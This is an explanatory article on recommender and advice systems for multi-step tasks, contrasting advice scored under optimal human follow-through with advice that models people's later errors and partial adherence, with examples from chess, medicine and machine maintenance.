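# Advice that assumes the person will act optimally afterwards, and what happens when they do not

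## How the value of a recommended action depends on what the person does next

Many computer systems recommend actions in tasks that take several steps, such as playing chess, treating a patient or cooking restaurant orders. Such a system usually scores each action by how well things would go if the person then chose the best available action at every later step. If the person doesn't, the score can be too high, and by different amounts for different actions, so the action with the top score is sometimes a bad one to recommend.

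A club player who is winning asks a chess engine for a move, and it recommends a capture that leaves king, bishop and knight against a bare king. From almost any starting position in this ending, the stronger side can force checkmate within 33 moves. But the mate works only in a corner of the bishop's colour, the defender will head for a corner of the other colour, and few people find the technique during a game without having studied it. Anna Ushenina, a women's world champion, reached this ending in the 2013–14 Grand Prix series, missed the win twice and had to accept a draw. The club player will probably do no better. The engine's score for the capture was correct only for a player who knows the technique. For this player, a duller move that kept a rook on the board might well have won the game.

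### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical model for such tasks is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states (the situations a person can be in), actions (what they can do in each one) and rewards (numbers that measure how good each step was). The odds of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the chosen action, so the description of a state has to include anything from the past that still affects the future. In chess, the state is the position, the actions are the legal moves, and the opponent's reply helps determine the next state. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, set the reward at 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss.

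A policy is the rule by which somebody chooses actions. It can be random, as when a chess player castles in a certain position 60% of the time and otherwise pushes a pawn.

The value of a state is the total reward a person can expect from there on, and it depends on their policy. In a four-by-four grid with exits in two opposite corners, a walker who starts next to an exit and knows the way gets out in one step, while one who picks directions at random needs 14 steps on average from the same square.

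An action also has a value: the reward it brings at once plus the value of the state it leads to. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses this one step at a time. Write s for the current state, a for the action, R for the immediate reward, and s′ and a′ for the next state and the next action. E stands for the expectation, the average over the possible next states. If every later step is optimal, the action value is

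Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

The "max" in the formula represents the assumption "and then acts optimally". It takes the value of the best next action, and because the Q* inside the brackets also contains a "max", the same assumption applies at every step until the task ends.

For a real person, the same equation has an average in place of the maximum:

Q^H(s, a) = R(s, a) + E[ average over a′ of Q^H(s′, a′) ]

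Q* is the value of an action if the person acts optimally afterwards, and Q^H is its value if they act as they usually do. Q* uses the maximum value among the next actions, while Q^H uses an average weighted by how often this person chooses each one, so Q^H is never higher than Q*. The gap is larger for actions that lead to difficult situations, so the two values can rank actions differently. The gap also compounds over successive moves. For example, a player who finds the right move 90% of the time will get through a line that needs ten right moves in a row only about 35% of the time.

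Chess engines give numbers very close to Q*. According to the documentation of Stockfish, the strongest engine, an advantage of 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning, and its developers calibrated that scale on games the engine played against itself. Stockfish reports a score of about 200 when its search reaches a winning ending that it can look up in a table of solved positions. It deducts slightly more from that score the more moves away the ending is, but it doesn't adjust for how hard a human would find the win.

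Lichess, a chess site, converts engine scores into winning chances using a curve based on games between players rated about 2300, who are strong but much weaker than the engine. An advantage of one pawn gives a winning chance of about 59%, and three pawns about 75%. These percentages are easier to read than engine scores, but they rank moves in the same order because the curve always rises. Lichess acknowledges that engine scores don't show how hard good moves are to find.

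Lichess also remarks that, from an engine's standpoint, good moves don't exist, because a move can only preserve a player's winning chances or reduce them. This follows from the "max", which makes a position worth as much as its best move if play continues optimally. When a person chooses the next move instead, the position's value, V^H(s), is the average value of the moves they might choose. Some moves beat that average unless all the moves the person might choose are equally good and no other move is better, so a recommendation can improve on what the person would otherwise have got.

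### A worked example

Suppose a person must choose between two options. Option A is worth 1 if they get the next step right and 0 if they get it wrong. Option B is worth 0.7 whatever they do next. This person gets the next step right 40% of the time.

Under optimal continuation, the person always gets the next step right, so Q* is 1 for A and 0.7 for B, and the system recommends A. Under human continuation, the person gets it right 40% of the time, so Q^H is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 for A and still 0.7 for B, and the system should recommend B. If the person got the next step right more than 70% of the time, both calculations would favor A.

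Whether the advice does harm depends on what the person would have done without it. Someone who would have chosen B drops from 0.7 to 0.4 by following the advice. Someone who would have chosen A loses nothing, but misses the improvement that better advice would have brought. Someone who would have tossed a coin has an expected value of 0.55 unaided. Optimal-play advice, which recommends the action with the highest Q*, lowers this to 0.4. Human-aware advice, which recommends the action that does best given how this person will respond and continue, raises it to 0.7.

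### When replacing a person's choice is safe

Imagine that an adviser steps in once and the person then carries on as they always would. The expected result of the recommended action is Q^H by definition. So replacing the person's action with one that has a higher Q^H raises their expected result, and the action with the highest Q^H raises it most. Narayanan and colleagues use the same quantity to decide when to speak. If the adviser has one intervention to spend in a whole game, the place to spend it is the position where the best available Q^H exceeds V^H by the widest margin. (In practice the adviser doesn't know which positions are still to come, and has to decide as the game unfolds whether to wait for a better opportunity.)

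The guarantee also holds when the adviser replaces more than one action. The policy improvement theorem, a basic result about MDPs, implies that an adviser can replace the person's action in any number of states without lowering the expected result, as long as each replacement has a Q^H at least as high as the action it displaces. The argument works backwards from the last replacement. The person continues as usual after it, so it does not lower the expected result. The replacement before it would not lower the expected result even if the person got no more help, and the later replacement can't make that result worse. The same reasoning applies to each earlier replacement, back to the first.

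Q* offers no such protection, because it measures what an ideal player would get from an action. This person can still do badly after taking an action with a high Q*, as the coin-tosser's fall from 0.55 to 0.4 shows.

The theorem assumes that the adviser knows the person's true Q^H and that the person's policy at other steps stays the same. But an estimate of Q^H may be wrong, and the person's policy may change, for example if they stop concentrating because an assistant is watching.

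Recommending the action with the highest Q^H never lowers the result, but Narayanan and colleagues point out that it may not be the best recommendation once an adviser can step in repeatedly, because Q^H leaves out the help still to come. In the example, if the adviser will also be there for the second step and the person is sure to listen, A is worth 1. If the person would listen half the time and otherwise fall back on their own 40% chance of success, A is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, the same as B. Advice that assumes optimal play therefore makes more sense the more of the task the adviser effectively controls.

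### Ignored advice, later errors and mistaken goals

A recommendation can fail because the person doesn't follow it ("ignored advice") or because they follow it and then make a mistake later ("later error").

Some studies isolate one of two problems: ignored advice or later errors. *When not to help* (2025) models a person who makes a series of decisions, each either correct or incorrect, and receives advice that is always right. Anyone who follows the advice decides correctly, so the only thing that can go wrong is that the person ignores it. Narayanan and colleagues isolated later errors in an experiment with chess players, who received the board with the recommended move already made. The players could not ignore the advice, so the only remaining problem was how they played afterwards.

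If a task has only one step and people ignore all recommendations equally often, the best action is still the best one to recommend, and the designer's problem is persuading people to take it. But if people make mistakes in the steps after the recommended action, that is a reason to recommend a different action.

In a long task with advice at every step, ignoring one recommendation also counts as a later error for the recommendations before it. A person who follows the fourth recommendation but ignores the fifth is left in a situation that suited someone who would keep following the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study this case with a model in which the person follows only a certain share of the recommendations, called the adherence level. They note that most algorithmic recommendations are calculated assuming perfect implementation,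 and they show that even rare departures can leave people far worse off than if they had kept to their existing practice.

All of this assumes that the person's goal is known. A different assumption, easily confused with optimal continuation, is that people's past choices reveal what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate it with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away. In their model of an online platform, users sometimes continue to the next item on impulse, whether or not they would want to on reflection. Longer sessions can then mean a happier user or a less happy one, so a platform that treats time spent as a measure of enjoyment may make users worse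 off while trying to help them.

The host misjudges what the guest wants, whereas an adviser who assumes the person will act optimally afterwards may know what the person wants but misjudge what they will manage to do. The difference matters when a designer tries to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. The person in the worked example gets the next step wrong 60% of the time, so a system that treated every choice as a sign of preference would infer that they often prefer an outcome worth 0 to one worth 1.

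Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their behaviour. Its methods typically assume that the people they learn from act optimally, as Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Their method instead assumes a known upper limit on how far each person falls short of optimal behaviour, and keeps every goal consistent with all of those limits. Some such outside information is necessary. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that it is generally impossible to work out both a person's goals and their pattern of errors from behaviour alone. For example, a record of lost chess games is equally consistent with a player who wants to win but plays badly and one who wants to lose and is very good at it. Calculating Q^H therefore requires knowing the goal from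 another source, such as the rules in chess.

### Why designers use Q* anyway

Q* is attractive mainly because it needs no model of the person. A designer who has the rules of the task, or a simulator of it, can compute Q* without observing anyone and use the same values for every user. Q^H differs between a beginner and an expert, and it changes as the beginner improves. Narayanan and colleagues describe the human policy as generally unknown. They had to estimate it from a huge archive of online games, and few other activities have comparable data.

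The assumption also comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI where most of these methods were developed, which is largely about machines that act for themselves. A program that computes Q* and takes the highest-scoring action at every step will continue optimally, so the assumption is true for it. The assumption becomes doubtful only when the program recommends an action to someone else.

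*Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) also uses Q*, defined as the reward from taking an action and then following the optimal policy, to choose tips for human workers. The paper justifies this by explicitly assuming that a tip mainly affects the decision it is about, and has little effect on performance through the situations the person meets afterwards. That may be reasonable for a small adjustment to a routine task, but it is false for options A and B, where all the harm from recommending A comes from the situation it leads to.

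Advice based on a model of the person can also lead to losses when the model is wrong. Suppose the system estimates that someone gets the next step right 40% of the time when the true figure is 90%. It will recommend B, and they will get 0.7 when they could have expected 0.9. That loss of 0.2 is smaller than the 0.3 that someone who really does succeed 40% of the time would lose by following advice that assumes optimal play, but with other numbers it could easily be larger.

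## A general model of advice that is followed only some of the time

An adviser who wants to allow for a person's later behaviour has to predict it, and a detailed prediction is hard to come by. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet get by with two inputs. One is the adherence level, written θ. The other is the baseline policy, which is what the person does when they don't follow the advice. The policy that the person carries out is then a mixture:

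policy carried out = θ × advice + (1 − θ) × baseline

A doctor with θ = 0.8 has an 80% chance, at each decision, of prescribing what the system recommends and a 20% chance of following their usual practice, which is the baseline. The model doesn't specify why the doctor departs from the advice. They may distrust algorithms, be short of time, or know something about the patient that the system doesn't. Given θ and the baseline, the adviser looks for the advice that yields the highest reward when it is followed only with probability θ. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet circulated the model as a preprint in 2022 and published it in the journal *Management Science* in January 2026.

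### Five states and two moves

A small example from the paper shows how two sensible plans can combine into a bad one. A person starts in State 1 and moves to State 2 or State 3. From there they move to State 4 or State 5, where they stay permanently. State 4 gives a reward of 1 in every period, and State 5 gives none. State 2 gives a single reward of 0.1. Rewards lose half their value with each period of delay (a discount factor λ of 0.5).

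Unaided, the person goes from State 1 to State 3 to State 4. They would go from State 2 to State 5, but they never reach State 2, so this flaw in their policy does no harm. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest thinking of State 2 as a new treatment that a doctor isn't used to prescribing. The adviser recommends going through State 2 to State 4, which gains the extra 0.1.

Someone who reaches State 4 after two moves earns 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 and so on, which adds up to 0.5, the value of the baseline. Someone who follows all the advice earns the same 0.5, plus 0.1 after one period of delay, which is worth 0.05, for a total of 0.55.

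For someone who follows only some of the advice, one more detail matters. The paper's advice also covers State 3, where it is to go to State 5. A fully compliant person never needs this recommendation, because they never reach State 3, but a partly compliant person may. The two moves can go in four ways:

| First recommendation | Second recommendation | Route | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
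| followed | followed | 1 → 2 → 4 | θ² | 0.55 |
| followed | ignored | 1 → 2 → 5 | θ(1 − θ) | 0.05 |
| ignored | followed | 1 → 3 → 5 | (1 − θ)θ | 0 |
| ignored | ignored | 1 → 3 → 4 | (1 − θ)² | 0.5 |

Multiplying each value by its probability and adding up gives

0.55θ² + 0.05θ(1 − θ) + 0.5(1 − θ)² = 0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95)

The second term is negative whenever θ lies between 0 and 0.95, so in that range the person would do better with no advice. At 90% adherence they get 0.455. The lowest value is about 0.274, at θ = 0.475, compared with 0.5 without advice. Mixing a policy worth 0.5 with one worth 0.55 can give less than either because both plans reach State 4 only if the person sticks to them, and someone who switches halfway ends up in State 5.

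Part of this loss comes from the recommendation for State 3, which is simply bad. The paper's advice is optimal for a person who starts in State 1 and never departs from it, but an adviser who ranked actions by Q* in every state would recommend State 4 from State 3. People who ignored the first recommendation would then carry on along their usual safe route. The third row of the table would be worth 0.5 instead of 0, and the total would be

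0.5 + 0.5θ(θ − 0.9)

This explains why the paper contains two thresholds that seem to conflict. The advice as drawn in the paper breaks even at θ = 0.95. The repaired advice breaks even at θ = 0.9, where Grand-Clément and Pauphilet say the best advice switches from the baseline to the new route. The repair roughly halves the damage. The repaired advice yields 0.46 at 80% adherence and about 0.4 at its worst, when θ is 0.45.

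In a companion case, State 5 gives a reward of 2 per period instead of nothing. The baseline is still worth 0.5 and the paper's original advice 0.55, but the two routes that switch between them halfway are now worth 1.05 and 1. The mixture is worth 0.5 + θ(1.05 − θ), which is more than both the baseline and full adherence for any θ between 0.05 and 1. Its highest value is about 0.78. Partial adherence does better here because the person's habit in State 2 happens to correct the adviser's mistake there, and the advice corrects the person's mistake in State 3.

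The advice in the companion case isn't optimal, so this is not a defence of optimal-play advice. The best plan goes through State 2 to State 5 and is worth 1.05. If the advice had been optimal, departures from it could only have lowered the result.

### Random and worst-case adherence

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the mixture formula holds even if the person doesn't decide whether to follow advice by a coin toss at every step. Their willingness to follow it can vary at random in any way that averages θ, as long as its level in one period is independent of its level in the others. Their argument is that the expected total is a sum of products with one factor per period, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. In the five-state example, this is why the chance of following both recommendations is θ × θ.

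Suppose an adversary sets the person's adherence separately for each state and each period, anywhere between θ and 1, to do the most damage. The best advice and the result it guarantees are the same as when adherence is fixed at θ. An adviser can always recommend what the person would have done anyway, so the best advice never includes an action that is worse than the baseline's, given how things will go afterwards. Following the best advice therefore never hurts, and the adversary does the most damage by setting adherence to θ everywhere, which gives the original mixture.

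The equivalence holds only for the best advice. If the advice assumes optimal play, an adversary who could choose any adherence from 0 to 1 would make the recipient follow the first recommendation and ignore the second, for a total of 0.05.

A designer who doesn't know θ exactly therefore needs only a lower bound. If θ is between 0.85 and 1, the advice for θ = 0.85 has the best worst case. In the example, that means recommending the baseline, which forgoes a gain of 0.05 if the person is fully compliant.

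This result depends heavily on the assumption that adherence is independent between periods. Someone who instead decides once, at the outset, follows all the advice with probability θ and otherwise ignores all of it. Their expected result is a weighted average of the results of the two policies, 0.5 + 0.05θ. With θ = 0.9, they get 0.545, compared with 0.455 for someone who decides separately at each step. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that for people who decide only once, the ordinary optimal policy is the best advice at any adherence level.

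### Solving the problem as an ordinary MDP

Finding the best advice takes no new machinery. The trick is to treat the recommendation itself as the action. Recommending action a in state s leads to the consequences of a with probability θ and to the consequences of the baseline with probability 1 − θ. Those blended consequences define a new MDP with the same states and actions, whose Bellman equation is

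V(s) = max over a of { θ Q(s, a) + (1 − θ) [average over a′ of Q(s, a′)] }

Here Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value V of the next state, and the average uses the baseline's probabilities. Any standard method for MDPs will solve this. There is always a solution in which the adviser makes the same recommendation every time the person is in the same state.

We can solve the equation for the five-state example by working backwards. State 4 is worth 2 to someone who has just arrived there, and State 5 is worth 0. State 3 is worth 1, because the person goes on to State 4 with or without advice. State 2 is worth 0.1 + θ, because the person goes on to State 4 only if they follow the second recommendation. So the adviser should send the person to State 2 only if 0.1 + θ exceeds 1, which puts the switch point at θ = 0.9.

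State 2 would be worth 1.1 if the person acted optimally afterwards, and 0.1 if they got no more help. Its value in this model, 0.1 + θ, lies between the two because the model weights future help by θ, the rate at which the person will accept it.

Small changes to the assumptions can make the problem much harder. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet consider a person who will follow the advice in only a limited number of states, and ask how badly a given piece of advice could turn out. Even approximating the answer closely is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

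### What the theorems promise

Optimal-play advice can do arbitrarily large damage. For any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1 and any amount of loss, there is a task in which a person with that adherence level loses at least that much compared with no advice. The paper's proof uses the five-state example with a discount factor close to 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, the baseline is worth about 98 and the detour through State 2 adds only about 0.1. Even with the repair in State 3, a person who follows 90% of the advice drops to about 89, and they would have to follow about 99.9% of it to break even.

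The theorem holds for every adherence level θ below 1, so no level of partial adherence is high enough to make optimal-play advice safe in all tasks. This matters more than the size of the loss, which anyone can increase by multiplying all the rewards in the task by a thousand.

Human-aware advice, computed for the person's actual θ and baseline, does at least as well as the baseline in every task, and its performance never falls as θ rises. For example, if a person follows 80% of recommendations, the adviser can make them behave exactly like someone who follows 60% by giving the advice meant for the less compliant person three quarters of the time and recommending the baseline otherwise. The more compliant person can therefore achieve anything the less compliant one can.

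The promise depends on accurate inputs. In the five-state example, an adviser who estimates θ at 0.95 when it is 0.85 will recommend the new route, and the person will get about 0.48 instead of 0.5.

As θ goes from 0 to 1, the best advice stays the same over a range of values and then switches. It switches only finitely many times, because there are finitely many ways to assign one recommendation to each state and any two of them can change order in the ranking only finitely many times. The last range includes θ = 1, where optimal-play advice is best, so every task has a level of adherence above which that advice is best. This level is 0.9 in the example with a discount factor of 0.5 and about 0.999 with a discount factor of 0.99. If the baseline is the best recommendation at some θ, it is also the best at every lower θ.

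Optimal-play advice is also right at every θ if actions bring immediate rewards but don't affect which state comes next. For example, if a clinic's patients arrive independently of one another and each needs a single decision, each patient is a separate one-step task.

### Two simulations

Worst cases don't show how much θ matters in an ordinary task, so Grand-Clément and Pauphilet ran the model on two problems adapted from earlier research. In the first, a machine wears out through eight conditions, the last of which is broken, and the operator decides in each period whether to repair it or wait. The reward per period is 20 when the machine is working, 18 during a normal repair, 10 during a long repair, and 0 when the machine is broken. Optimal-play advice is to wait in the first four conditions and repair from the fifth on.

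The second problem is a simplified model of drug dosage. A patient moves between five levels of health, and may die. The reward for each period the patient is alive is 20 on a low dose, 15 on a medium dose and 10 on a high one, because heavier treatment is more invasive. The optimal policy is a low dose at the two healthiest levels and a high dose at the other three.

| Task and baseline policy | Optimal-play advice is the best advice from | Largest loss |
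|---|---|---|
| Machine, operator always waits | θ = 0.88 | 13.34% |
| Machine, operator repairs only after a breakdown | (loses at most 0.5% from θ = 0.35) | 4.01% |
| Dosage, always low | θ = 0.82 | 6.52% |
| Dosage, always medium | θ = 0.51 | 0.97% |
| Dosage, always high | θ = 0.20 | close to 0 |

The percentages measure how far optimal-play advice falls short of human-aware advice at the worst value of θ. Because the baseline is human-aware advice rather than no advice, a loss of 13.34% doesn't mean the operator would have been better off without advice.

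The baseline matters as much as θ. If a patient otherwise takes a high dose, adherence hardly affects what the system should recommend. But for a patient who otherwise takes a low dose, optimal-play advice is best only if they follow at least 82% of it, and the World Health Organization has reported that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness can be as low as 50%. A designer who measured θ but assumed that patients otherwise take a high dose could easily miss this problem.

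Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recommend checking how an algorithm performs across the range of adherence levels before deploying it. The simulations give decent support for that check, which takes little effort. They can't show that the model describes real operators or patients, because the simulated ones are programmed to follow its formula.

### Learning the adherence level, and staying silent

In practice, a designer has to estimate θ. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets the adherence level differ by state and by recommended action, and develops algorithms that learn it. It also gives the adviser the option to say nothing.

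Chen and colleagues use a slightly different formula from the mixture above for what happens when a person rejects advice. The person takes the recommended action with probability θ, and otherwise chooses among the remaining actions in the usual proportions. So if a player would find the right move 95% of the time unaided but accepts that recommendation only 90% of the time, recommending it makes the right move less likely. This can't happen in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, because a person who ignores the advice may still choose the same action by habit. Recommending the baseline in that model is equivalent to giving no advice, whereas in Chen and colleagues' model giving no advice can be strictly better.

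Constant advice can also be annoying, so Chen and colleagues impose a penalty β on the adviser for each recommendation. They prove that the adviser then makes recommendations only where good advice, from that point to the end of the task, would be worth at least β more than no advice. A designer can rank moments by importance by raising β and seeing where the adviser still makes recommendations. The penalty may be hard to choose, so the paper also offers an intervention budget, which limits the average number of recommendations over the task. The two versions are closely related, since a tight budget acts like a high penalty.

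Chen and colleagues tested this on a version of the video game Flappy Bird, in which a bird crosses a grid of 7 by 20 cells, collecting stars and avoiding walls. The first part of the map has almost only stars, the second almost only walls, and the third has both. One scripted player chased stars and the other avoided walls. Both accepted 90% of recommendations, except for a steep double climb, which they accepted 70% of the time. With a penalty of 0.3 for giving advice, the adviser learned to advise each player mainly where that player was weak. It gave the star-chaser almost no advice in the first part, but did advise it in the second and third. It mostly gave the wall-avoider no advice in the second part, but did advise it in the other two.

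When only θ is unknown, their algorithm starts by assuming that the person will follow all advice, and lowers its estimate as refusals come in. Higher adherence always allows a better result, so overestimating θ also means overestimating the achievable result. The algorithm therefore tries advice that might work well, and quickly learns whether the person will take it. In the simulations, it learned faster than a leading general-purpose algorithm.

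The drawback is that the first recommendations assume the person will play optimally afterwards, and that person bears any losses while the system learns. The theoretical guarantee limits the number of games in which the advice falls short by more than ε. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is H²S²A/ε², where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions. For the Flappy Bird grid with ε = 1, that is about 23 million games. The actual number could be lower because this is a worst-case bound, but the guarantee is of little use to a single user.

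The cautious approach of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet starts from the lowest plausible θ instead. This protects the user from the beginning, but it can leave the adviser unable to improve the estimate. As they point out, when the advice and the baseline agree, nobody can tell whether the person followed the advice or did what they always do. In the five-state example, an adviser who puts θ at 0.8 will recommend the baseline and learn nothing about whether the person would now accept something better.

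*A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Malikopoulos, 2023) addresses the case where the algorithm is given neither θ nor a model of the environment. The algorithm estimates how often the person follows its recommendations and improves those recommendations over time.

In *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026) give each recommendation its own unknown distribution of responses, instead of dividing responses into following and ignoring. They argue that knowing how often people refuse isn't enough when some alternatives are worse than others, because what people do instead also matters. For example, a driver who always brakes a little less than the car suggests should get a suggestion to brake a little harder than is ideal. The best recommendation here differs from the best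 action, even though the task has only one step.

The system learns from records of how people responded in the past. To protect their privacy, the database adds random noise to each action before releasing it, and the algorithm corrects for the noise on average. If the designer knows an upper limit on how often people depart from the advice, the algorithm can discard some recommendations without consulting any records, because another recommendation would do better however people acted when they didn't follow the advice. In simulated car-following, the method of Ma and colleagues did better than a recommendation that assumed drivers would comply. However, the drivers were synthetic, and the test scored only a single step, so it didn't measure the effect of later errors. The method also assumes that people's responses didn't change while the records were being collected.

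### What a single number leaves out

The original model gives a person the same θ for a routine recommendation as for a baffling one. The five-state example shows how much this can matter. Let θ₁ be the chance that the person follows the first recommendation and θ₂ the chance that they follow the second after reaching State 2. With the repair in State 3, the value of the advice is

0.5 + 0.5θ₁(θ₂ − 0.9)

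Whether the advice helps or harms depends entirely on θ₂. How often the person follows the first recommendation only scales the gain or loss. Someone who always follows the first recommendation but follows the second only 80% of the time gets 0.45, which is worse than they would have done without advice. Someone with the two rates swapped gets 0.54 and is better off with the advice, although both people average 90% across the two recommendations.

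An overall adherence rate is therefore weak evidence that advice is safe. Safety depends on the adherence rate at steps where a lapse would do serious harm, and that rate may well be lower than average. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give the example of practitioners who are more inclined to override an algorithm when a patient is critically ill. They also expect people to accept a recommendation more readily when it is close to what they would have done anyway.

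Their framework can handle this. They show that the problem still reduces to an ordinary MDP if θ varies by state, or by state and action. But this requires estimating many more values, and even overall response rates are available for only some kinds of advice, such as collision warnings to pilots.

A less obvious difficulty is that the baseline may be unknown. In the repaired example, all the harm comes from what the person does in State 2, which they never visited before the adviser sent them there, so records of their past behaviour would contain nothing about it. If they would choose State 4 half the time when left to themselves in State 2, the new route would break even at θ = 0.8 instead of 0.9. A designer can guard against this uncertainty by planning for the worst baseline consistent with the data. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that this remains computable if what the designer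 assumes about one state doesn't constrain the others. For a state with no data, planning for the worst baseline means assuming the person will take the worst possible action there.

The model also treats each departure from the advice as unrelated to the advice's quality. A doctor who overrides the system after noticing something at the bedside will tend to reject bad recommendations and keep good ones, and field studies of overriding have found cases where workers' extra information improved results. Letting θ vary by state doesn't capture this, because the state would have to include what the doctor noticed, and a system with that information could have given better advice.

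Finally, θ may depend on the adviser's own record. A person may become more willing to follow recommendations after receiving good ones, and less willing after a run of odd ones. The mixture formula ignores this effect of each recommendation on future adherence. A designer could add trust to the state, and Chen and colleagues mention research that does so by treating trust as a hidden quantity that the machine has to infer. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet doubt that a full treatment would be computable for tasks with many stages. They prefer to keep re-estimating θ from recent behaviour, because a rule for how trust changes has to assume why people ignore advice, and it could fail if that assumption is wrong.

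## Chess: recommending a single move

Chess allows a much fuller description of a person than an adherence level and a baseline policy do, because players of all levels have left records of billions of games online. Narayanan and colleagues used such games to predict how well a player of a given rating would do after a recommended move. They then compared an adviser that recommends the best move for a perfect player with one that recommends the best move for the actual player. This is the most direct test so far of the assumption that people act optimally after taking advice.

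### An earlier version on a grid

One of the four researchers, Chien-Ju Ho, had already tried the idea on a toy problem in *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers* (Yu and Ho, 2022). Yu and Ho simulated a walker on a 10 by 10 grid, with each cell worth some number of points. The walker starts in the middle and takes 20 steps. Each step goes in the chosen direction 70% of the time and to a random neighbouring cell otherwise. The walker plans badly in a known way, either looking only a few steps ahead or giving too much weight to rewards close at hand.

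A designer who wants the walker to collect more points can offer a bonus for a particular step. The bonus must be at least as large as the difference in value, by the walker's estimate, between the step the walker prefers and the one the designer prefers. Bonuses can therefore be small where the walker is nearly indifferent, and a budget limits their expected total. Yu and Ho prove that a designer who assumes the walker plans perfectly, when it is actually short-sighted, can get an arbitrarily small share of the achievable reward.

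Three hundred online workers also played the game, and they could see only the points within one to three cells of their position. Workers offered bonuses collected about 119 points more than those offered none, and the bonuses totaled about 50 points. A designer who assumed perfect planning would have offered no bonuses, because the workers already shared the designer's goal. In the unaltered games, the short-sighted model predicted 54% of the workers' moves, compared with 33% for a model of perfect planning.

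However, the experiment made the workers short-sighted by hiding distant points from them, so a bonus offer also gave them information about cells they couldn't see. Chess players can see the whole board and still make mistakes.

### A model of human play

Narayanan and colleagues used data from games to learn how chess players make mistakes, because no simple formula describes this. They followed a method from *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020), which trained neural networks to imitate human moves.

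Weakening a chess engine until it loses as often as a beginner doesn't make it play like a human. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that Stockfish is poor at predicting human moves even when it can look only a few moves ahead. Weakened engines also hold on to an advantage too well. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) compared a version of Stockfish set to a rating of 1500 with Lichess players of about that rating. From positions at move 30 with an expected score of 0.75, the engine went on to average 0.81 and the people 0.64.

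Narayanan and colleagues took 256 million positions from blitz games on Lichess, in which each player has only a few minutes. Most games in the archive are between mid-rated players, so they drew equally from every 100-point band of ratings between 400 (close to a beginner) and 2800 (a level that few masters reach). They then took a network built for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, and trained it further on these positions. Given a position and a rating, the network outputs the probability that a player of that rating would make each move, which estimates the human policy, and the player's chances of winning, drawing and losing, which give an estimate of V^H.

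The network takes in the current position but not the moves that led to it. That is almost always enough for the rules of chess, but less adequate for predicting a person, who may be halfway through a plan. *Otter* (2026), which presents a different model of human play, reports that adding the last 20 moves raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 47.6% to 52.9%. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) also reports a substantial gain from including the previous seven positions. Its model, Maia-3, predicts 57.1% of moves on a widely used test set, compared with 52.0% for an older model without history. Narayanan and colleagues expect human-aware advice to improve as models of people improve, so better results than theirs are probably possible.

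### The two advisers

One adviser recommends whichever move Stockfish rates highest. This is optimal-play advice, like the tips for kitchen workers that Bastani and colleagues derived from an optimal policy.

The human-aware adviser, which Narayanan and colleagues call Valuemax, uses the network to predict the game's result after each legal move, given the player's own rating. It recommends the move with the best predicted result. Chess gives no reward until the game ends, so this prediction is already an estimate of the move's Q^H. The adviser doesn't calculate variations. Its only information about later mistakes comes from the results of the games in its training data.

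If players of a certain rating often fail to win with bishop and knight against a bare king, the human-aware adviser should predict a worse result for the capture that leads to that ending than for a move that keeps a rook.

### Why a single recommendation should use Q^H

An adviser who can step in only once should recommend the move with the highest Q^H, because the player chooses every later move alone. The gain from the advice is that move's Q^H minus V^H, the player's expected result without help. The adviser should recommend Stockfish's move only when it also has the highest Q^H.

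The adviser has only the network's estimates of Q^H. When it picks the move with the highest of twenty or more estimates, that estimate tends to be too high, so the move will usually gain less than predicted.

Choosing when to speak is an optimal stopping problem. The adviser should step in when the gain available now is at least as large as the expected gain from waiting. Narayanan and colleagues leave this problem for future work. Timing can make a large difference. In games between two copies of Stockfish weakened to a 1500 rating, Keren let the full-strength engine make a single move for one side. When that move came at a random moment, the side's average score was 0.512, about the same as with no help. A rule that compared the present gain with the value of waiting raised it to 0.705.

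### One move in half a million positions

To compare the advisers, Narayanan and colleagues took 100,000 random positions from real games at each of five ratings: 800, 1200, 1600, 2000 and 2400. In each position they tried Stockfish's move, the human-aware move and the move the player had made. After each move, the model of human play finished the game 64 times, playing both sides at the player's rating, for a total of 32 million simulated games per adviser.

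The human-aware move had the highest win rate at every rating. Its lead over Stockfish's move was more than 2 percentage points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 points for players rated 2400. This fits the explanation that later mistakes cause the gap, since stronger players come closer to the optimal continuation that Stockfish assumes.

The differences are small, but they come from changing one move at a random point in a game. In many positions the two advisers will recommend the same move, or one side will be winning so easily that the choice doesn't affect the result.

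More seriously, no people took part. The human-aware adviser chose moves using the model's predicted results, and the same model then played out the games. If the model predicted its own games accurately, that adviser could hardly lose. The adviser's win therefore mainly shows that the model's predicted results are consistent with the moves it plays. The size of the lead and how it shrinks as players' skill increases are more informative, although both describe simulated players.

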